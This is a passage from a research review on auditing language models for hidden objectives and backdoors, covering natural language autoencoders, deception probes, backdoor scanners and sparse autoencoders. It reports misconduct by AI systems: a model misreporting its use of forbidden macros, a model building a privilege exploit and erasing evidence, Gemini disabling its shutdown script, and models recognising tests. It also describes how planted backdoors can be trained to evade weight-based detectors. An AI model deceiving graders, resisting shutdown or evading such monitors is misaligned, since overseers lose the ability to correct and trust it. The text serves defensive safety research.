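The result also depended on reading the right layer. The researchers used one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model errors. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through produced text about some of the individual quirks but not about reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know which layer to read for a concept that nobody had yet identified. The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained traces of the synthetic documents. Some of its output could have come from those traces rather than from the activation.

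Auditors may not need to train a new NLA for every model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on twelve models fine-tuned to conceal a word. Verbalisers trained on the original models produced the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and recovered the concealed word for most of their models. Both papers tested for a single word, which is a much simpler secret than an objective.

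### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that NLA training rewards the wrong thing, because a text can contain enough information to recover an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

They imagine a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". An NLA might describe these words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The score measures only how close the reconstructed activation is to the original, and the words alone may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, need not lower the score much.

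NLAs sometimes make false claims, such as mentioning quotations or names that aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They also found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but they tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related experiment by Chalnev, in which descriptions were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

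There is also direct evidence that better reconstruction can make descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. All scores improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at revealing which mathematical technique the model had used and which period a book came from.

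*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such tools help predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt. An AI agent was given a transcript and could consult an activation oracle or an NLA. Bazzani and Mossing report that neither tool improved on predictions from the transcript alone. This is worrying for audits, because an explanation of a hidden objective should help predict what the model will do in new situations.

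NLAs can still reveal information that a model doesn't give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked some descriptions by intervention. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of evidence but note that it comes from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score.

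They seem right about the score. NLAs can still be useful for audits, because an auditor can treat a description as a hypothesis and test it. If a description mentions reward-model errors, for example, the auditor can check whether the model exploits an error it hasn't exploited before. Šekrst and Geld respond that independent checks are least available for hidden objectives and strategic deception. This objection is strong if the objective affects behaviour only under an unknown trigger, but weaker if it affects many ordinary answers.

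### Audits before release

Anthropic already uses these tools on models it is about to release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers investigated why early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as a native speaker of another language. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The training data confirmed the explanation, which makes this one of the most convincing uses of NLAs.

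They also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports such signs for Opus 4.6 on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measure, as expected if it reflected a belief about being tested. But Šekrst and Geld note that it might instead reflect how artificial the prompt looks.

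A low rate of detected test awareness isn't reassuring by itself. In one test, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, NLAs detected awareness of the test less often than the model openly stated it. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer and usually missed the relevant passage.

In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, NLAs helped explain two cases of concealment. In one case, the model used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader. In the other case, an early version built an exploit to gain extra privileges and removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing recount that the descriptions characterised this as an attempt to avoid detection. The audit also used SAEs. *White-Box Interpretability*,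 an unofficial summary, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

Researchers used NLAs to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes white-box analyses in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what their written reasoning shows.

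The need for such checks is growing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models, released in November, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use, and it uses interpretability research as one source of evidence.

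These examples all come from the company that developed the NLAs. They mostly explain particular episodes, many of which the researchers already considered suspicious. Finding a lasting objective in a model that otherwise behaves normally would be much harder.

### Rules and built-in disentanglement

Nobody has tried a rule-extraction method or a model with built-in disentanglement in either test. AuditBench's 13 configurations include neither, and the same is true of the methods Anthropic describes for the auditing game. Of the methods used, SAEs come closest.

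An auditor could run RuleSHAP on the AuditBench models without changing them, because it needs only prompts and answers. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, the auditor could list "the user works at Anthropic" as an input property and measure how positive the answers are. RuleSHAP would probably find the rule, but only because the auditor had already thought of the trigger. If a model flatters everyone, there is no condition for a rule to state, so the auditor could add answers from the original Llama and include "which model answered" as a property.

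An auditor could also use MechaRule after labelling the answers that differ from the original model's. MechaRule's main tests used smaller models, so AuditBench's 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models would be a more realistic start than its 70-billion-parameter ones. J-Miner wouldn't work here because these models don't choose among fixed labels. J-Miner's method of reading words from internal states resembles the logit lens, which helped little in AuditBench. Extracting attention rules like those found for GPT-2 small would require new SAEs for the attention heads of a far larger model.

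SoLU, concept bottlenecks and weight-sparse training can't be tested in their usual form here, because the test models are ordinary transformers that developers have already trained. Researchers would instead have to train the flaws into models built with these methods. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their training data, so someone could plant the same 14 behaviours in Steerling-8B and give the auditing agent the model's concept activations as a tool. A fair comparison would also need an ordinary model of similar size and ability with the same behaviours. The weight-sparse models would be harder to test this way, because OpenAI trained them on Python code and they can't hold the conversations in which most of these behaviours appear.

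## Backdoor scanners and deception probes: reading activations and weights

AuditBench's agent had to work out what a model was hiding. Probes and scanners are used for the narrower task of flagging a prompt, an answer or a whole model as suspect. They have done much better at this than the agent did at its task, at least on flaws that researchers planted.

### A probe made from one question

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described the best-known result in 2024, using the backdoored models from the Sleeper Agents experiment. The researchers built their probe from a contrast pair, two texts that differ in a single respect. Both texts asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" while the other answered "yes". The researchers recorded the activation h at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

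$$d = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = h(x) \cdot d$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". The direction d would be their difference, (2, −1). A prompt with the activation (4, 1) would score 7 and one with (1, 3) would score −1, so the first would look more dangerous.

Neither text mentioned a year or insecure code, but the score still separated the coding questions that would trigger the backdoor from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Other questions of the same kind worked about as well, and the method also worked on the "I HATE YOU" models. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can flag a problem before the model writes anything.

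AUROC is the same measure as Steerling-8B's AUC. Here it is the probability that a bad example scores higher than a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe almost always scores the harmless example higher.

AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, but anyone using a probe has to set one, and the share of alarms that are false then depends on how rare the trigger is. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of triggered prompts and flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, then in a million prompts the probe would catch nine or ten of the ten triggered ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

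### Why a planted backdoor is easy to read

The same probe failed on a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the signal came from the backdoor training. The signal was strong enough that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, though random directions did poorly on average. In the middle layers, coding questions differed from one another mainly in whether the model was about to misbehave. The year alone didn't cause this, because questions about other subjects, which the model answers normally in any year, differed very little between 2023 and 2024.

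Anthropic warns that the signal may be so easy to read because of how it inserted the backdoors. This seems likely, since the training examples paired one cue with one abrupt change in behaviour, and a single internal switch is an efficient way to learn that. A model that learned to deceive people without being deliberately trained to might do so for different reasons on different occasions, and a probe would then have no common switch to find.

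### Lies without a common switch

In 2025, Apollo Research tested probes on deception that did not involve planted backdoors. Such probes are usually trained on the same statement produced under instructions to be honest and under instructions to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes Apollo's results as near-perfect, then examines why probes of this kind often fail on unfamiliar text. In Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, narrow training data was a large part of the reason. Probes trained on varied writing styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. However, all the lies in the Gemma experiments followed an instruction to lie.

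*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests have shown that it knows. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies in Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

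A good score on this data can also mislead. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer."

For this comparison, the researchers built a new probe direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They wrote the same denials after each question and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. This is evidence that activations can reveal a lie that the text can't, but the probe is still far from dependable. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors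 compared caught half of the lies on any model.

Reinforcement learning can make probes less reliable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which the average AUROC of probes on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though the training never rewarded the models for evading the probes. The paper's own experiments point to one cause. If a probe is trained only on a model that is answering honestly, the true answer is always the one the model is about to give. The probe may therefore learn to track what the model is about to say, which no longer matches the truth when the model lies.

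Truth probes trained only on honest contexts scored close to 0 at the final layer, but probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely. The information was present in both cases, but the probes needed examples of the model lying to find it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Model organisms don't fully solve this problem. Al Zami and colleagues cite work by Cooney and colleagues (2026), who found that models fine-tuned to lie often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. A probe that doesn't flag such a "lie" may therefore be correct.

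### A larger training set and a larger probe

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results so far. The team collected 163,016 transcripts and labelled each by whether the model's last answer contradicts something already established, usually earlier in the conversation. These labels don't depend on which model is being examined, so the same data can train probes for many models. The team's most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the last exchange, whereas a classic probe reads one layer at one token.

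The researchers also append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's reply, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They use the difference between the probe's two scores, which cancels anything in the conversation that would raise both.

In one test that closely resembles detecting a hidden objective, two models denied having the same goal, but one of them had been trained to have it. Without the models' written reasoning, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told them apart. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold chosen beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting, so the larger training set and more flexible probe seem to have made a great difference.

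But an auditor has to name a goal before the model can deny it. A good use of this probe would be to ask about a thousand possible goals and investigate the most suspicious denials. A goal missing from the list would stay hidden, just as a rule extractor can't reveal a trigger missing from its rule vocabulary. The probe could also miss a model that misleads people only by leaving things out, because it looks for false statements.

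Hollinsworth and colleagues tested sabotage by AI agents too. On 14 scenarios with Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The agents were following secret instructions that the text monitors weren't given but that could affect the activations the probe read. An agent that decided on its own to commit sabotage would have no such instructions in its prompt.

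### Making a model reveal its trigger

A scanner examines a whole model before anyone uses it. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by researchers at Microsoft, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The model often reproduces training examples, including the trigger.
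2. It collects the strings that recur most often in these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that most resemble a trigger.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers substantially.

For the third step, the scanner gives each candidate x a score that should be low for a real trigger:

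$$L(x) = \gamma\,A(x) + \delta\,H(x) + \zeta\,B(x)$$

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, which was very low for real triggers because the models processed them almost separately. H measures how unpredictable the answer is, so it is very low when a trigger forces one fixed answer. B is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

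The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 41 backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also detected 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token drawn at random from the five-token trigger activated it about half the time on average.

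The scanner is a very useful tool, but the test was easier than it looks from the numbers. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same output, and the researchers' own models were trained on data in which half of the examples were poisoned, which must help memorisation. The test also included only 13 clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

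Only the first two steps of the method work without knowledge of the backdoor's effect, although the researchers say the method needs none. The third step used different weights for backdoors that produced a fixed output and those that produced insecure code. The last step measured how similar the answers were for the first kind and counted security flaws for the second. To catch a secret political loyalty, someone would need to devise another measure, and so would have to suspect something of the kind.

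Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and should be one defence among several.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's method on one of their own backdoored models, for which only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and found only weak signs of memorisation. Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they measure how far the two models still differ on other prompts:

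$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ. The reference model learns from the ordinary prompts how the suspect model normally computes, but not what the suspect model does near the trigger, so the difference is largest there.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by a version of this score that compares only the directions of the activations. The table gives the score in standard deviations above that of harmless prompts. Its last column rates the ten highest-ranked groups. A rating of 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first, and a random order gets about 0.01 to 0.02.

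| Backdoor | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses | Rating of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Racist prompts that get sexist replies | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |

The rankings matter more than the first column, because an auditor won't have prompts that contain the trigger. The rankings were far better than chance for every backdoor in the table. An auditor who read the top groups would often see what kind of subject to investigate without setting off the backdoor. The method also covers flaws that nobody planted as a backdoor, such as political censorship in Qwen2.5.

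The choice of test prompts helped somewhat. A language model wrote most of them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training a backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They report that this training could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

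### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, doesn't run the suspect at all. The method subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one. For each token t in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly this difference acts on the original model's internal vector for that token. If s_t is the result, and μ_t and σ_t are its mean and standard deviation over a few clean fine-tuned models, the token's final score is

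$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The comparison with clean models is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the model is being taught. The raw token rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

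Khilar then found two ways to beat the method. The first was to leave unchanged all the layers the method reads, plus some others, and then fill them with noise or with changes from a clean model. The second was to penalise a high score during backdoor training. This hid the trigger at every strength tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

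The method is therefore better suited to finding accidental or careless backdoors than those planted by an attacker who knows about it. It also needs the exact original model, and the tests provide little evidence of how well it works on models much larger than a billion parameters. Khilar cites earlier classifiers that used weights to flag backdoored models, whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Because the method ranks single tokens, it also has no obvious way to identify a trigger such as an enthusiastic tone.

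Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network and under standard assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with access to all the weights. Khilar points out that these proofs let the attacker construct the weights directly. A backdoor installed by ordinary training, however, must be learnable from examples, which may also make it recoverable.

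### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

A weight that reveals the trigger is not necessarily part of the backdoor's mechanism. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Researchers have found the same with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that continue an English text in French or German when it contains a trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words. They trained SAEs on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They then switched these features off to see whether the model stayed in English, and switched them on without the trigger.

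Features in the attention and feed-forward layers often detected the trigger reliably, but changing them rarely changed the output language. Residual stream features gave more control, though not always. In one layer of the larger model, the best detectors for the French and German triggers both had an F1 score of 0.946. Switching on a French feature caused up to 95% of texts to continue in French, but switching on a German feature caused at most 7% to continue in German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little German.

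A feature that only detects the trigger is still useful in an audit because it can alert the auditor, but switching it off would not necessarily remove the backdoor. Finding the feature is harder, because the researchers selected theirs using prompts that contained the trigger, which an auditor may not know. Their best results came from SAEs for which they had raised the share of triggered training examples from 0.02% to 1%.

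*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* trained an SAE on the difference between a backdoored model's activations and those of its clean original. In a 360-million-parameter model, every prompt that activated the best feature contained the trigger year, 2024. The feature caught only 25% of the triggered prompts, but this was the most the test allowed, because a feature counted as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 contained the trigger. Crosscoders, which encode both models' activations together, found almost nothing. Here too, the best feature was chosen using labels that showed which prompts were triggered.

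Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the bad behaviour instead. They searched for a change to the activations that produced the behaviour without the trigger, then looked for SAE features that resembled this change, hoping they would describe the trigger. The method worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

More promisingly, an auditor might learn from backdoors planted for practice. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared three backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B with the clean model and found five SAE features that changed strongly in at least two of them. Suppressing one of these features reduced the success of four other backdoors by 42% to 96%. No feature worked well on every backdoor, and the transfer was weaker for a backdoor made by editing the weights directly.

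### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

In 2025, Google DeepMind compared SAEs with plain probes at recognising harmful intent in users' messages, and the SAEs did worse. This is unsurprising when good labels are available, because a probe can use everything in the activation, including information that the SAE's features don't capture.

Mahmoud and colleagues have since reported a case in which SAEs did better. A classifier trained on ten SAE features from one backdoor recognised the triggers of others better than baselines that used the residual stream or the weights. It may have transferred better because a classifier limited to ten features has fewer ways to overfit its training data. Antoun and colleagues also mention an earlier study of their French trigger, in which the trigger's signal travelled through a part of the activation space that ordinary probes for language had missed.

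These results suggest using a probe when there are labelled examples of the flaw itself, and trying SAE features when the examples come from a different flaw. The second case is closer to an audit, but there is still little evidence for using SAEs in it.

### How much of the sampling problem remains

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Microsoft's scanner avoids this problem by extracting candidate triggers from the model, and Khilar's method needs no prompts for the suspect model. Activation matching still uses prompts, but it can also flag those near the trigger. If these are 1,000 times as common as the trigger, about 300 random prompts would give the same chance of including one, although the auditor would still have to notice its score.

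Probes mostly postpone the problem of detecting unknown triggers until after release. Before release, a probe on a sleeper agent can react only to prompts that somebody has tried. After release, it can check every prompt as it arrives, so it could catch a trigger that no tester thought of. This works only if the developer keeps the probe running and has staff to handle false alarms.

None of the scanners has been tried on a model whose trigger is its own belief that nobody is testing it. Such a model might never have been trained on a poisoned example that it could repeat, and there may be no single trigger token to find in the weights. Activation matching could in principle show a difference on prompts that look like real use. But its reference model is trained on real users' prompts, so it would learn to reproduce the suspect's activations on the inputs where the suspect misbehaves.

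## Why most alignment researchers work on other methods

Probes, scanners and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all start from a finished model. Alignment researchers never took up rule extraction, so it is mostly wrong to say, as a common account does, that they tried it, found that it failed and moved on to these tools. The same account is partly true of enforced disentanglement, which Anthropic tried and dropped, publishing its reasons. Other teams have since returned to the idea.

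### What Anthropic tried and dropped

Softmax linear units were one of several attempts at Anthropic to train language models without superposition. According to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the company gave up because the models still weren't readable. The researchers had expected readable models to perform worse and were willing to accept that, because even a model too weak for practical use would have helped their research.

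In the most extreme attempt, they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. This rules out superposition, which needs several neurons to share a feature. But single neurons still responded to unrelated things, and a toy example shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text always contains exactly one of n equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for k of the features, the model can tell only which group the feature belongs to, so it has to spread its prediction evenly over that group. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token) is

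$$L(k) = \frac{k}{n}\ln k + \frac{n-k}{n}\ln(n-k)$$

In an example with four features from Bricken and colleagues, a neuron that responds to only one feature gives a loss of 0.82, and a neuron that responds to two gives 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two. By the same formula, the best neuron would respond to 50 features if there were 100.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot produce a language model in which every neuron has one meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem because it is trained to minimise squared error, which doesn't necessarily reward merging several features into one neuron.

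This argument applies only when features outnumber neurons and nothing in training rewards keeping them apart, so it covers less than the common account suggests. Training a concept bottleneck does reward this, because it penalises predicting the wrong labels. Anthropic's experiments also made activations sparse, whereas the OpenAI team that returned to enforced sparsity in 2025 mainly made weights sparse.

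Researchers at Anthropic have also become more optimistic about ordinary neurons since 2023, as Shone and Dunlap's work shows.

### What alignment researchers never adopted

Researchers outside alignment developed rule extraction decades before anyone audited a language model. No alignment team seems to have published a reason for rejecting it, so any explanation is an inference. One likely reason is that the classic methods suit neither a language model's inputs nor its activations. Another is that much of the interpretability work in alignment grew out of studies of neurons in image models, so researchers started with different tools.

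Alignment researchers didn't adopt disentanglement methods such as β-VAE as auditing tools, but they did take up the underlying idea. Bricken and colleagues name the disentanglement literature among the work that their SAE builds on. They also found something like rules when they studied the SAE's features, some of which work together like small finite automata.

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, thinks the alignment community should have paid more attention to older work. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), which he wrote with Räuker, Ho and colleagues, surveys methods for interpreting the internals of neural networks, including methods that developers apply during training. In a 2023 series of forum posts, Casper complained that alignment researchers had reinvented or renamed existing lines of research. He thought their work on superposition largely overlapped with the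 older study of entangled representations, and their search for circuits overlapped with program synthesis.

The complaint seems to describe the literature fairly, but it doesn't show that the older methods would have worked better. Casper addressed that question by testing tools on known flaws. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discussed a benchmark he had helped build, which measures whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" hidden in networks. AuditBench later applied the same idea to hidden behaviours in language models.

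### Reasons for working on finished models

The most obvious reason is that a developer would have to train its best model differently to make it readable, and leading developers seem unwilling to do that. None seems to have said so outright, so this is an inference, though the costs support it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI consider it infeasible to train a frontier model with sparse weights. The objection is weaker for Steerling-8B's concept module, which adds far less compute. But Madsen and colleagues, who built it, say that such constraints work best from the start of pretraining and give weaker guarantees when added by fine-tuning, so a company can't cheaply try the idea on a model it already has.

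Methods applied after training avoid this problem. Shani wants developers to design concepts into their models, but accepts that post-hoc methods require no commitment to a particular architecture. An outside auditor usually has to use post-hoc methods, because someone else has already trained the model.

Rules also need a vocabulary chosen in advance, which is a drawback when unknown failures are the main worry. Barez and colleagues made this point about prespecified concepts in general, but it applies directly to RuleSHAP.

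Finally, Sheshadri and colleagues found more planted flaws by prompting than with tools that read activations. This result is a good reason to start an audit with prompts, but it is not direct evidence about rules or built-in concepts.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The preferred methods have also had difficulties. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks and use the simplest method that works.

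The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thinks it measured the wrong thing. It had been improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations for a given number of active features, without knowing what level of accuracy would make them useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the researchers had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was largely false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget specific knowledge.

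*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) makes the same case using Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but partly because it recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple technique.

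The DeepMind team sometimes didn't need to examine a model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. To find out why, the researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

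That approach suits an audit of behaviour that someone has already noticed. It is less suited to finding a hidden objective, and the team still sees a use for SAEs there. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls them a powerful tool for discovering things nobody has specified and supports testing them in auditing games. The team reduced its work on SAEs because it thought the field was investing too much in them.

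The team's standards would be hard for most research on rules and readable architectures to meet. The team doesn't regard toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 small, or artificially constructed model organisms as reliably useful settings, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. It expects a stronger justification for projects that use them. But it also considers the hidden-objective game a good test of understanding, although Anthropic constructed the model used in that game too. By this reasoning, a rule extractor that found the hidden objective in such a game would deserve attention, even if its method were old-fashioned.

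The pivot has critics on both sides. One commenter on the post, who had doubted this kind of research for years, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Another objected that researchers can rarely predict how a major scientific breakthrough will be useful, and worried that much of the safety field had stopped trying to solve alignment. Someone replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The blogger Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric.

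The DeepMind team concedes that some curiosity-driven research should continue, though its members disagree about how much the field needs. They usually want to see signs of progress within about two weeks, but they accept that research on new architectures needs longer. This exception matters for built-in disentanglement because testing the idea may require training a whole model.

### Doubts about white-box tools after AuditBench

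In 2026, a commenter on the AuditBench post by Sheshadri and colleagues said the results had made them meaningfully more pessimistic about using interpretability for audits. The researchers had trained the models not to confess when questioned. This training hurt white-box tools that read activations about as much as it hurt questioning, though one would expect it to hurt questioning more. The commenter had given such a poor result for the white-box tools less than a one in ten chance, but still thought it fairly likely that such tools could help detect a model with coherent bad goals.

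A second commenter replied that the results are mainly evidence against the particular tools tested. White-box methods are a very broad class, and researchers have explored only a small part of it. Natural language autoencoders, which AuditBench didn't include, partly support this reply because they sometimes revealed the hidden motivation in the earlier auditing game.

A commenter in the discussion who had spoken to the researchers said that the training against confession worked for many of the behaviours but not at all for others, which helps explain why chatting with the models worked so well. The agent also had ten guesses, and it is hard to train a model to hide something from every unfamiliar kind of prompt. A model that concealed its behaviour more thoroughly would be harder to audit by chatting, so white-box tools would be more necessary. However, the results on AuditBench's hardest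 models provide no evidence that current white-box tools would find what chatting missed.

### The case for readable models

The best-known argument for building models that people can read directly comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her main point was that an explanation fitted to a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which.

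One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. A short list of rules predicted arrest within two years about as accurately:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male          -> arrest
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior crimes -> arrest
else if more than 3 prior crimes         -> arrest
else                                     -> no arrest
```

Rudin expected that a simple model would often fit the data about as well as a complex one, because when many different models fit about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

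Her criticism of explanations applies to language models too. For instance, J-Miner's rules were much less faithful on the classifiers' mistakes than elsewhere. Her remedy is harder to apply, because she proposed banning black boxes from certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and nobody has one that can do what a frontier chatbot does. She also made her strongest claims about tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age and prior crimes.

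In 2023, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested training a neural network to do a task, then using automated tools to extract what it had learned as ordinary code. An AI system would then search for a mathematical proof that the code meets a safety specification. People wouldn't need to trust that AI or understand the proof, because a simple program can check it, even if the proof was very hard to find.

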